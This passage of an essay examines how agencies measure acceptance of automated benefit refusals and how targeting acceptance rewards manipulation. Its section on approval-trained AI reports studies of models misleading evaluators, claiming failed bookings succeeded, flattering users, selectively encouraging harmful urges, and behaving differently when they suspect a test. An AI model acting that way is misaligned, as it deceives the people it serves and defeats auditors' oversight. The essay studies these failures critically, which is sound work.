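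The effect on commenting matters because a user can break the rules less often just by commenting less. Suppose a user writes 20 comments a month and the platform removes four. If she then writes only five and the platform removes one, her violations have fallen by three-quarters, but the share of her comments that break the rules is still 20 per cent. A platform should therefore report the number of later posts along with the share it removes. If the share also falls, she may have accepted the rule, become afraid to say anything controversial, or learned to spell a slur in a way the software doesn't recognise.

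A newer field experiment tried to prevent losses. In *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024), Horta Ribeiro and colleagues randomly chose which of about 97,000 people posting in 33 Reddit communities would get a warning, while still writing, if their draft seemed to break a rule. The warnings increased the number of posts that stayed up and reduced moderators' work. The benefit agency could similarly warn applicants about a missing payslip before they submit the form, which would probably spare some people a refusal. The people it still refused would then be a different group, with fewer simple paperwork errors, so their trust could look lower than last year's even if the agency had treated every applicant better.

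## Checking whether people accept right decisions more than wrong ones

The right-wrong acceptance gap measures how much less often people accept a system's wrong refusals than its right ones. If acceptance is evidence that a decision deserves it, the gap should be above zero. If people accept both kinds of refusal equally often, the overall acceptance score is the same no matter which refusals were wrong, so an agency can't use it to judge whether its refusals are right.

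Research on automation uses a similar standard. People's trust in a machine is *calibrated* if they rely on it when it is right and override it when it is wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) applies this aim to AI advice. Although a refused applicant can't override the decision, she can object to it.

### Two systems with the same errors

Suppose two systems each refuse 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. They make identical decisions, but system B sends a more persuasive letter.

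| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly refused people who accept | 720 of 900 (80%) | 810 of 900 (90%) |
| Wrongly refused people who accept | 30 of 100 (30%) | 85 of 100 (85%) |
| Overall acceptance | 75% | 89.5% |
| Right-wrong acceptance gap | 50 points | 5 points |
| Wrong refusals among people who accept | 4% | 9.5% |
| Wrong refusals among people who don't accept | 28% | 14% |

An official who looked only at overall acceptance would choose B, under which 85 wronged people accept instead of 30.

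The last two rows show how much a single answer reveals. Before asking an applicant anything, the official would put the chance that refusing her was wrong at 10 per cent. Under A, that chance drops to 4 per cent if she accepts the decision and rises to 28 per cent if she doesn't. Under B, hearing that she accepts barely changes it. Checking every objection would also find more errors to correct under A (70 in 250 objections) than under B (15 in 105).

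A large gap doesn't make A a good system, since it wrongs just as many people. *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolářová and Schmude, 2026) argues that institutions, not the people affected, should be responsible for checking whether automated decisions are correct.

The gap can shrink when a system improves. Suppose A wrongly refuses 100 people. In 70 cases the error is obvious, and seven of those people accept the decision. In the other 30 the error is hard to spot, and 23 people accept. If the agency fixes every obvious error, acceptance among the wrongly refused rises from 30 to 77 per cent and the gap falls from 50 points to 3, even though 70 fewer people are wrongly refused. The agency therefore needs to publish the number of wrong refusals next to the gap.

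People can also accept right decisions more than wrong ones without recognising any errors. Wrongly refused applicants probably had higher hopes, on average, than rightly refused ones, and may object because they are more disappointed. If the agency asked applicants before the ruling what they expected, it can compare rightly and wrongly refused applicants who expected the same result.

### Finding the wrong refusals

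Appeals reveal only some of the errors, so the agency has to look for the rest itself:

1. Draw a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed. Mix in some approvals, so that reviewers can't assume that every case was a refusal.
2. Ask the refused people in the sample whether they accept, before anyone tells them what the review found.
3. Have independent reviewers decide each case without seeing the system's decision or whether the person appealed.
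4. Compare acceptance between the people the reviewers would also have refused and the people they would have approved.
5. Correct the wrong refusals and pay what the agency owes.

Reviewers need more than the original file to judge whether a decision was right. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes decisions that are right on the evidence considered from decisions that are right in fact. Suppose an applicant's payslip shows an income over the limit, but part of it is back pay that the rules exclude, and the form has no place to mention this. A reviewer who saw only the form and the payslip would call the refusal right. If the applicant then objected, the agency would count her as someone who didn't accept a right decision, which would make the gap in acceptance between right and wrong decisions look smaller than it is.

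American unemployment insurance already has much of what this check needs. Every week, states draw random samples of paid and denied claims, which trained investigators reconstruct, according to the US Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*. *Proposed Performance Standards for Equitable Access to Unemployment Insurance* (2023), from the workers' rights organisation NELP, explains that investigators also obtain missing information and do their own fact-finding. In 2020, investigators found that 17.68 per cent of denials based on past earnings were improper nationally, and 45.01 per cent in New Mexico. For denials based on how the person left their job, the national figure was 10.25 per cent.

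An agency with such a programme could calculate the gap by adding a short survey. It would also have to hide the original decisions from its investigators, who may lean towards the same answer if they know that the state denied a claim.

### What the reviews cost

Suppose 5 per cent of the benefit agency's refusals are wrong. Reviewing 600 of them would uncover about 30 errors. If about half of those 30 people accept, the margin of error for their acceptance rate is:

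1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 30) ≈ 0.18

That is 18 percentage points either way. The margin for the gap is about the same, because the 570 rightly refused people add very little uncertainty. A study of this size could detect a gap of 50 points, but not one of 5. Halving the margin would take about 2,400 reviews.

These figures assume that everyone answers the survey. If only 40 per cent do, the agency has answers from 12 wrongly refused people and a margin of error of about 28 points, even if the people who reply are typical.

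Samples designed to measure error rates may be too small to measure the difference in acceptance between right and wrong decisions. In a specimen report from the US Department of Labor, investigators reviewed 128 denials based on earnings and found 11.55 per cent improper, plus or minus 5.95 points. A sample of that size is useful for checking accuracy, but it includes only about 15 people who were improperly denied.

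The agency could get more precise results by reviewing a group with many errors. If 15 per cent of refusals to self-employed applicants are wrong, 600 reviews would uncover about 90 errors and the margin would be about 10 points. The result would, however, apply only to self-employed applicants.

### When reviewers disagree

Even a few reviewer mistakes can badly distort the gap when wrong refusals are rare. Suppose 30 of 600 refusals are wrong and reviewers misjudge 5 per cent of all cases. They would label about 57 refusals as wrong, but only about half of those would actually be wrong. If people truly accepted 80 per cent of right refusals and 30 per cent of wrong ones, as under system A, the measured gap would be about 25 points instead of 50.

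At least two reviewers should therefore decide each case independently. If they still disagree after a third opinion or further fact-finding, the agency should treat the case as disputed rather than label the decision right or wrong. It could give each disputed case to five reviewers and check whether applicants are less accepting of the decision when more of the reviewers would have approved the application.

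Disagreement also shows the minimum rate of mistakes. If seven of ten reviewers would refuse an application and three would approve it, at least three of them are wrong, whichever answer is right. Freiesleben and colleagues prove a similar result for AI models that have equal claim to be correct. If 30 per cent of these models would approve an application and the rest would refuse it, a model chosen at random has at least a 30 per cent chance of deciding it wrongly. They recommend telling applicants when equally good models disagree about their case.

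Some questions have no right answer, such as whether a hardship is severe enough to deserve a discretionary payment, but reviewers can still check whether the agency followed its rules and considered the evidence. The US Department of Agriculture does something similar when it reviews decisions to deny, suspend or end food benefits. It checks the procedure, notice and timing as well as the decision itself. In fiscal 2023, it found at least one kind of fault in 44.5 per cent of cases. Because that figure includes procedural faults, it is not the share of people who should have received benefits.

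The agency could use such reviews to compare acceptance after proper and faulty procedures. This comparison can classify people differently from one between right and wrong outcomes. Some people who really owed money under Robodebt would count as rightly ruled against if reviewers looked only at the debt, but as wronged if reviewers looked at how the government established it.

### Why explanations can fail to expose errors

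A person has to notice something wrong with a refusal before she can object to it for that reason. The Dublin experiment on AI-assisted court rulings couldn't show whether explanations help people notice such problems.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that standard explanations of AI decisions rarely give people enough evidence to overturn one. A *counterfactual explanation* names a change that would have reversed the decision, such as "with $20 less income a month, you would have been approved". The applicant may think that she and someone earning $20 less should get the same answer. If she is right, the system has made a mistake about one of them, but the mistake could be approving the other person. If the law sets a strict income limit, there may be no mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar limits for two other common kinds of explanation.

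A wrong entry in the applicant's record, or a relevant fact that the system never considered, is much stronger evidence. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) gives the example of Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has the wrong figure for her debts. If the bank tells her that a lower debt-to-income ratio would have changed the result, and names the ratio, she can spot the mistake. But many other changes might also have reversed the decision, and the bank may mention one of those instead. Showing Aisha the records the bank used would be simpler and more reliable.

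A company could also deliberately choose an explanation that hides its mistake, which Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh call "explanation hacking". As a remedy, Huang and Grote propose letting people test several changes of their own, with help from a case worker. They also distinguish evidence strong enough to start a review from evidence strong enough to overturn a decision. A refused applicant should need only enough evidence to start a review, since the agency holds most of the files.

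### Experiments with right and wrong decisions

John-Mathews (2021), in *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability*, came close to measuring the gap in acceptance between right and wrong decisions. In June 2020, 800 people imagined that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan. In half the versions, the algorithm used the applicant's sex. Some people got no explanation, and the rest got a points system, a chart of how much each factor mattered, or a counterfactual. The table shows how many wanted to contest the refusal.

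| Explanation | Sexist refusal | Other refusal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points system | 55% | 39% | 16 points |
| Chart of factors | 66% | 43% | 23 points |
| Counterfactual | 37% | 20% | 17 points |

With only about 100 people in each version, none of these differences was statistically significant. People who got the counterfactual objected least to both kinds of refusal. Without an explanation, 58 per cent of people wanted to contest the sexist refusal, compared with 37 per cent of those who got the counterfactual (p = 0.1). The counterfactual mentioned only the size and length of the loan, so it gave no hint that the applicant's sex had mattered. John-Mathews warns that a company choosing explanations to minimise complaints would tend to choose ones like this.

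The points system was a weak test. It gave women 37 points and men 39, but the applicant scored 201 and needed more than 210, so a man with the same record would also have fallen short.

Education seemed to matter a great deal. Among people who saw the points system or the chart, 78 per cent of those with higher education wanted to contest the sexist refusal and 47 per cent wanted to contest the other refusal. Among people with less education, the figures were 36 and 32 per cent. A benefit agency could therefore find a respectable average gap between how often people contest wrong and right decisions, but almost no gap among the applicants who find its letters hardest to understand.

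Other experiments vary both the explanation and whether the AI is right, but they ask people to use the AI's advice rather than respond to a ruling against them. Mishra and colleagues had 240 people judge the prices of used cars with help from an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered factual questions with help from an AI that was right half the time. The last column is equivalent to the acceptance gap.

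| Task and help | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car prices, no explanation | 69.9% | 60.0% | 9.9 points |
| Car prices, explanation | 74.6% | 62.3% | 12.3 points |
| Facts, answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Facts, explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Facts, links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| Facts, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

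In the car experiment, explanations made people follow correct advice more often but didn't help them catch mistakes. The gap between how often people followed correct and incorrect advice grew slightly, but the increase was not significant. For factual questions, people started out agreeing with wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Links to sources reduced agreement with wrong answers, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one.

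Some explanations exposed an error by contradicting themselves. In one, the claim that over two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil was followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7 per cent of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 per cent when it was consistent.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer benefit on logic questions from the American law school admission test. AI explanations raised agreement with correct answers from 62.5 to 89.2 per cent. When the AI was wrong, the share of people who found the right answer themselves rose from 27.5 to 47.5 per cent. On visual puzzles, people who got AI explanations found the right answer in only 16.2 per cent of cases where the AI was wrong. This was the lowest rate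 of any group, but the groups had just 20 people each and did not differ significantly.

The results probably differ because people can check an argument about a logic question against the question itself, while an explanation of how an AI judged a car gives the buyer little more information about the car. A refused applicant has an advantage over most of these participants because she knows her own circumstances. If the letter gives her recorded income as $2,400 and the limit as $2,000, she can compare the recorded income with her payslips, which she couldn't do if the letter only described the algorithm in general terms.

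Reassuring people about a decision could make them less likely to catch errors. Mishra and colleagues showed some people two assessments by an AI, one based on a car's photographs and the other on its specifications. When the assessments agreed, seeing both raised the share of people who followed correct advice from 70.8 to 80.0 per cent, but cut the share who rejected wrong advice from 37.5 to 25.0 per cent. Both assessments came from the same model, and the AI was no more likely to be right when they agreed. Telling people in a refusal letter that a second automated check had confirmed the decision might have the same effect.

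### Empty and misleading explanations

An explanation can also distract people from checking a decision. Eye tracking in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) showed that people looked at the AI's explanation instead of the shift plan they were supposed to check. But the explanations did not significantly change how often people accepted the AI's recommendations.

An empty reason may have less effect when more is at stake. According to *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021), Ellen Langer and colleagues found in 1978 that uninformative explanations stopped working when the stakes rose, while informative ones still worked. People who badly need a benefit may therefore be less swayed by a phrase like "applicable regulations" than the participants who rated other people's refusal letters.

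A plausible but false explanation can win people's trust even when the stakes are high. In *How do I fool you?* (2019), experts assessed a bail-decision model that used race and gender. Only 9.1 per cent of those who saw the actual model trusted it, but misleading explanations that left out race and gender led others to trust it.

*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) describes an experiment in which users distrusted a very inaccurate classifier whatever explanation it gave. Nonsensical explanations lowered trust in a moderately accurate one. But a refused applicant usually sees only one decision, so she can't tell from repeated obvious mistakes that the system is inaccurate.

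### Whether people should accept a mistaken ruling

Some philosophers would object that wrongly refused people may have as much duty to accept the decision as anyone else. In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates refuses to escape from prison although he thinks the jury wrongly condemned him. David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that a verdict from a proper trial can bind people even when it is mistaken. If everyone obeyed only the rulings they agreed with, courts could settle very little. On this view, a gap near zero might be a good sign, and people who accept system B's wrong refusals might be doing their duty.

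Socrates accepts the verdict only in the sense that he abides by it. He doesn't believe that it is correct. A refused applicant can likewise abide by a decision while thinking it wrong and preparing an appeal. The survey statement "I am willing to let this decision stand" doesn't separate these attitudes, so an agency that wants to interpret the gap needs more specific statements. With invented figures, the answers might be:

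| Statement | Rightly refused who agree | Wrongly refused who agree | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I think the refusal was correct" | 70% | 20% | 50 points |
| "I will abide by the refusal unless a review changes it" | 90% | 85% | 5 points |
| "I do not want to appeal" | 80% | 30% | 50 points |

A healthy system could produce the small gap in the middle row. Small gaps in the other rows would be worrying even if Estlund is right, since nobody has a duty to believe a false statement about their own income. And appealing a decision isn't disobedience, because a fair process gives people a chance to have mistakes corrected.

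People who don't appeal a decision may not have accepted it, so the survey should ask why they didn't appeal. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) cites a survey in which some social media users had not appealed because they didn't know how or expected no reply. The agency also shouldn't discourage appeals from people it rightly refused in order to widen the gap in acceptance between right and wrong decisions. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* describes theories that say contesting a decision matters for a person's dignity as well as for correcting errors.

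Any duty to abide by a decision also depends on what the agency did. Kolářová and Schmude want deference to be "informed", meaning that people have had a chance to scrutinise the decision and reflect on it. They cite a food donation project in which the people affected helped choose the algorithm's priorities and became more willing to accept decisions that sent food elsewhere. An applicant has much less reason to defer when nobody read her evidence, even if the agency refused her politely.

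A refused applicant has almost nothing to comply with, so the agency will learn more from whether she thinks the refusal was correct and whether she wants to appeal than from whether she abides by it.

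## How making acceptance a target rewards manipulation

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. A hospital told to shorten its waiting list can treat patients sooner, but it can also delay adding them to the list. Similarly, an acceptance score may be informative while nobody's budget or career depends on it, but much less so once a minister sets a target of 80 per cent.

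Manipulation can arise without anyone intending to deceive. If the benefit agency tries ten refusal letters and keeps the one that most people accept, it will end up with a persuasive letter, but not necessarily an honest one. If it trains an AI system to write letters that people accept, the same selection happens faster and separately for each kind of applicant.

### What the score rewards

Suppose 15 per cent of the agency's refusals are wrong, and that 80 per cent of the rightly refused and 30 per cent of the wrongly refused accept the decision. Overall acceptance is:

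(0.85 × 80%) + (0.15 × 30%) = 72.5%

The agency could raise this figure by making fewer mistakes or by writing a more soothing letter.

| | Refusals that are wrong | Rightly refused who accept | Wrongly refused who accept | Overall acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 15% | 80% | 30% | 72.5% |
| Fewer mistakes | 5% | 80% | 30% | 77.5% |
| Soothing letter | 15% | 90% | 40% | 82.5% |

Cutting the share of wrong refusals by two-thirds might take years of work on records and staffing, and it adds 5 points. The soothing letter adds 10 points without correcting any decisions. An agency that never made a mistake but kept the old letter would score 80 per cent, less than one that switched to the soothing letter and left its error rate unchanged.

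The score rewards accuracy more when the gap in acceptance between people refused correctly and people refused wrongly is larger. Here the gap is 50 points, so each percentage point cut from the share of wrong refusals adds half a point to acceptance. With a 5-point gap, like that of the more persuasive system in the earlier comparison, cutting the share from 15 to 5 per cent would add only half a point. A letter that narrows the gap therefore weakens the agency's reason to fix its mistakes.

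The soothing letter in the table leaves the gap at 50 points, so an agency that watched only the gap would miss its effect. Counting the wronged people who accept would reveal it, because their number rises from 45 to 60 in every 1,000 refusals.

### Six ways to raise the score without deciding better

The agency could raise acceptance by giving in to people who are likely to complain. Suppose that, of every 1,000 people it now refuses, it approved 50 because they had lawyers or a history of complaints. If none of those 50 would have accepted a refusal, acceptance among people refused would rise from 72.5 per cent (725 ÷ 1,000) to 76.3 per cent (725 ÷ 950). eBay could raise its satisfaction scores just as easily by paying more claims. A random check of approvals would expose this, because the undeserved ones would cluster among people who had complained before.

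An agency judged on acceptance could also raise its score by refusing people who rarely protest, such as those who read the language poorly or fear losing another benefit. If it issues 1,000 refusals, moving 100 wrong ones from a group in which 20 per cent accept to one in which 60 per cent do would raise the acceptance rate by 4 percentage points without changing the number of mistakes. An automated system trained on past acceptance might learn to do this from postcodes or earlier claims, even if no official intended it. A high error rate in the groups that appeal least is the warning sign.

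If the agency counts a missing appeal as acceptance, it can raise measured acceptance by hiding the appeal link, asking for more documents or taking so long that people give up. Appeals would then fall, but the share of people who say in a survey that the refusal was correct would stay the same.

Another way to raise acceptance is to invite comments that don't affect decisions, for example through a comment box that nobody reads. An auditor can check for this by rerunning cases with the applicants' comments deleted. If no decision changes, the comments have no effect.

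Lowering expectations raises acceptance because people take a loss more easily if they saw it coming. The agency could warn every applicant that most applications fail. This warning is useful if true, but exaggerating it makes refusals less disappointing and may stop eligible people from applying. If the agency exaggerated, applicants surveyed before the ruling would expect a much lower chance of success than the actual approval rate.

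Finally, a language model can tailor its reasons to each person. It might appeal to fairness in one letter and to the tight public budget in another, depending on which argument seems likely to persuade the reader. An auditor should check whether people refused on the same ground were given different reasons, especially if the differences depend on their temperament or history rather than the facts of their cases.

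### Winning people over by process alone

Long before chatbots, psychologists found that a process could win people over without affecting the result. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley gave students a work task for which an experimenter set the workload. As MacCoun recounts, they assigned the students at random to three groups:

- Some had no chance to comment on the workload.
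- Some heard a demanding but tentative schedule and gave their views. The experimenter then announced a schedule closer to what they wanted.
- Some heard that the decision was final, but that the experimenter would welcome their comments. After listening, the experimenter calmly repeated the original decision.

Students who spoke before the decision gave the highest fairness ratings, but they had also got easier work, so the more revealing comparison is between students who could comment only afterwards and those who could not comment at all. Commenting afterwards made the process seem fairer and students feel more in control, even though the experimenter had told them their comments would change nothing. Lind and his co-authors thought this effect even more likely when a decision-maker hides that comments are useless.

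This was a real adverse decision, though being given an unwelcome workload in a laboratory matters far less than losing a benefit. In the experiment by Fulay and colleagues, people who lost a simulated vote also trusted the result more after seeing profiles that the researchers had picked to match the result.

MacCoun warned that whoever controls a procedure can exploit people's wish for voice and dignity, and gave two examples from around the time of a study of injury lawsuits. In one, the lawyers had worked out a settlement, but the plaintiff wanted her day in court. The judge put on a robe, led her into an empty courtroom and let her tell her story from the witness chair. She then agreed to settle. In the other, an insurance executive asked MacCoun and a fellow researcher how to make meetings with claims adjusters more formal, so that fewer customers would contest their claims.

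The judge may not have wronged the plaintiff. She wanted a judge to hear her story, one did, and she could still have rejected the settlement. The insurer's plan is harder to defend, because a more formal meeting would not make the company's decisions more accurate.

The sociologist Erving Goffman described the general technique in a 1952 essay, *On Cooling the Mark Out*. The mark is a swindler's victim, and cooling him out means helping him accept his loss and go home quietly. Goffman thought store complaint departments did something similar.

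Many scholars dislike this line of argument because it seems to treat ordinary people as dupes. MacCoun shares some of that discomfort, and notes that many psychologists regard coming to terms with a loss as healthy. MacCoun proposes comparing what people believe about a procedure with what it does, which researchers can do without judging whether the outcome was just. This works well for the benefit agency, where anyone can check whether comments affect decisions. The point about mental health applies less well there, because coming to terms with a loss makes sense when nothing can change it, and a wrong refusal can still be changed until the 90-day appeal period ends.

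People's standards also shift once they know the result. MacCoun cites a 1999 study by Tom Tyler, Yuen Huo and Lind in which people choosing a procedure in advance cared about getting the best outcome, but afterwards judged the procedure by how it had treated them. People who had not yet applied might therefore judge the agency's comment box more harshly if the agency told them exactly how it works. MacCoun cautions that people can deceive themselves before a decision as well as after, so the earlier judgment isn't necessarily right.

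### AI systems trained on approval

Developers train many language models on human approval. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers then train the first model to give answers with high predicted ratings. A benefit agency could train a letter-writing system the same way, with acceptance as the rating.

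Two studies from 2024, on models that are small by today's standards, showed how this can go wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to judge a model's answers before and after training. The evaluators had three minutes to check an answer about a long passage and ten minutes to check a computer program. Training raised the share of answers they approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were hardly any more likely to be correct. The evaluators had become worse at spotting mistakes:

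| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | Predicted approval of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a passage | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Computer programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators' approval of wrong answers corresponds to acceptance among people who were wrongly refused. This approval rose after training because the models invented more convincing evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the checks people usually ran. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the rise. When Wen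 and colleagues rewarded a model for being correct instead, it misled people far less often, which suggests that the choice of target was the cause.

Wen and colleagues attribute the result to Goodhart's law, and add that developers who spot-check a few answers can fall for the same errors. Officials who read a sample of the agency's letters could be fooled the same way. An automated detector did little better than guessing, although a similar method had caught deliberately planted deception almost perfectly in another model.

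Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. One task comes close to an adverse decision because the assistant has bad news to deliver. It tries to book a ticket and the booking fails. Users can't see the failure, and they tend to give a bad rating if the assistant admits it. The model learned to claim the booking had succeeded, carry on as if nothing had happened, or talk the user out of the trip, for instance by bringing up the weather.

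The researchers then had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the model being trained from learning to lie about bookings, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect. If the benefit agency banned false statements from its letters but still rewarded acceptance, it might get truthful letters that persuaded people the benefit was not worth having.

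In another task, users told a chatbot therapist about urges such as taking drugs, and only 2 per cent of users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging those urges. The model learned to recognise these users and encourage their urges, while giving nearly everyone else sensible advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity were no different from the original model's. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. If the agency's letters manipulated only 2 per cent of refused applicants, a random review of 600 refusals would include about 12 manipulative letters, and average acceptance would hardly change.

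The users in this study were AI models, so the study shows what behavior training on ratings can produce, but not how many real people would give the ratings that lead to it.

Later research studied *sycophancy*, meaning excessive agreement and flattery, using current models and real people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did, even when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law.

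Sycophancy also changes people's minds. In an experiment in a 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic model or a more candid one. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the sycophantic model were afterwards about 1 point more convinced that they were in the right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also thought its answers were better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained its model on such reactions would make it more sycophantic.

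A refusal letter can flatter the applicant, even though flattery can't make the refusal good news. It could praise her honesty and tell her that her frustration makes sense, while leaving out the income figure she would need to check. Cheng and colleagues studied advice, not refusals, so it is a guess that such a letter would work.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models try to please whatever scores them. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents that made opposite claims about the preferences of its *grader*, the automated process that scores its answers. They used training because a capable model might realise it was being tested if its instructions stated the preferences. The models were versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training.

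In one task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the job. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time after reading that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent of the time after reading that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the later version's behaviour depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

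This could undermine an audit of the agency's letters. A system trained for acceptance might write informative letters when a case looked like a test and soothing ones otherwise. Auditors should therefore examine letters that real applicants received, as well as any the system writes for the audit. Højmark and colleagues did not study letters or refused applicants, so the danger is plausible but untested.

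None of these four studies trained an AI system to tell people that they had lost something. The workload experiment and the simulated vote did examine how people react to losing, but neither trained an AI to gain acceptance. Combining the two kinds of evidence requires an inference, which seems reasonable because a letter-writing system would also earn its score from people who can't easily check what it tells them. A refused applicant knows her own circumstances, but that may not be enough to protect her. Wen's evaluators had the passage in front of them and earned $3 for a correct judgement instead of $1.50, and they still approved more of the wrong answers.

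### Telling good reasons from manipulation

The agency could fairly reply that good reasons also raise acceptance. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026), a law article about AI in government, argues that people accept unfavourable decisions more readily when they understand the reasons, and that AI could replace standard refusal letters with individual ones at little cost. Its sample letter tells a disability claimant what the medical evidence failed to establish, which jobs the claimant could supposedly still do, and what evidence an appeal would need. A claimant who reads that letter, finds it correct and decides not to appeal has not been manipulated.

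Suppose the benefit agency sends a letter like this. Acceptance rises from 80 to 90 per cent among people rightly refused. Among those wrongly refused, it falls from 30 to 20 per cent because the letter shows them what to check. If 15 per cent of refusals are wrong, the honest letter raises overall acceptance from 72.5 to 79.5 per cent. The soothing letter still scores higher, at 82.5 per cent, even though twice as many wrongly refused people accept the decision under it (60 in every 1,000 refusals instead of 30).

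Three tests help to tell the two kinds of letter apart. The first is whether the stated reasons are the true ones. Caputo warns that an explanation must give the actual reasons for a decision, "not a *post hoc* justification designed to discourage appeals", and calls for safeguards against manipulation from within the agency. The same danger exists when officials write the letters. American law requires agencies to rely on the reasons in their original record, but Caputo thinks such rules have limited effect because nobody can see how an official really reasoned.

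An automated system is easier to check because an auditor can rerun a case. If a letter gives the reason for a refusal as an income of $2,400, above the $2,000 limit, the auditor can rerun the case with an income of $1,900 and nothing else changed. If the system still refuses, income was not the only obstacle and may not have mattered at all. The risk of a false reason is greatest when a separate language model writes the letter and is given only the result, since it can produce a plausible reason for almost any decision.

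Asking a model to explain itself is a poor substitute for rerunning the case. Williams and colleagues let some of their trained models reason in writing before answering, and the models almost always used that reasoning to justify harmful advice as good for the user.

A letter can give the true reason for a refusal and still not help a wrongly refused person object, so the agency also needs to test whether it helps. It could randomly send each refused person one of two letters and compare acceptance among those wrongly refused. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 30 to 40 per cent, it would need answers from about 360 wrongly refused people for each letter. If 15 per cent of refusals are wrong, the agency would have to review about 2,400 refusals per letter, even if everyone replies.

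A cheaper method is to use old cases in which the agency has already found and corrected a mistake. Volunteers could read the applicant's papers with one letter or the other, and the agency could count how many find the mistake. This shows which letter helps more people find the mistake, but not how many real applicants would object, because the volunteers won't know everything the applicant knew.

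The remaining test is whether the method would still work if people were told about it. The agency could say in each letter that it chose the wording because it helped people find mistakes, and this would do no harm. But saying that it chose the wording because people like the reader appeal less often after seeing it would probably ruin the effect. The insurer's formal meetings would probably also lose their effect if the adjuster began by explaining the purpose of the formality.

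However, a practice can still raise acceptance after it is disclosed without correcting any wrong decisions. In the workload experiment, commenting made the process seem fairer even though the experimenter had told participants that their comments would change nothing. The agency could print the same admission above its comment box and might keep much of the benefit. This would deceive nobody, and hearing people out may be a decent thing to do, but it wouldn't help a wrongly refused applicant get her money.

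Caputo also proposes that an AI system explaining a refusal should help the person appeal, by setting out the deadlines, the steps and the evidence that would strengthen the case. This would be most valuable to people who can't afford a lawyer. But if the agency scored the system on acceptance, the system would lose points whenever it helped someone appeal, just as the booking assistant did whenever it reported that a booking had failed.

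## Reporting the result and deciding what it may be used for

An agency that keeps acceptance scores away from the system that writes its letters still has to decide who sees the scores and what happens when they change. American courts and police departments have run similar surveys for years. The courts tend to combine the answers of winners and losers. In two police departments, managers saw the figures every month and mostly carried on as before.

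### Courts that survey winners and losers together

CourTools is a set of performance measures for American state courts. Its survey of court users dates from 2005, according to the National Center for State Courts' *Measuring Access and Fairness in Remote Court Proceedings*. The center's guide *Access and Fairness* (2022) sets out the current version, which has ten questions about access, such as whether the forms were clear, and six about fairness for people who took part in a hearing or trial. They rate statements such as "I had a chance to tell my side of the story" from 1 to 5. The court then compares its average with a goal, 4.2 in the guide's example.

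None of the survey's questions is about whether the person won. The center's reason is that treatment shapes people's experience of court more than winning does, but a court that uses the survey can't check this itself. Suppose winners give an average score of 4.5 and losers 3.5. If the share of winners among people who reply rises from 50 to 60 per cent, the court's score rises by 0.1 even if it treats people no differently.

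Other differences in who replies affect the average. When the Massachusetts Trial Court ran the survey in June 2023, lawyers and jurors gave higher ratings on every measure of fairness than other court users, who were mostly parties. The Nebraska Supreme Court Access to Justice Commission's *Court User Survey Report* (2022) found that lawyers rated fairness significantly higher than the public did. The center tells courts to leave lawyers out, and a court that includes them will probably look fairer. In the Oregon Judicial Department's *Access and Fairness Survey Pilot Courts Report* (2018), 80 per cent of in-person replies came from two of the four courts, which collected data for only a day or two.

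Courts can also recruit people with posters that carry a link to the survey. The court then doesn't know how many people saw the link and ignored it, so it can't calculate a response rate or work out how much the missing answers might have changed the result.

### Police officers' conduct and citizens' ratings

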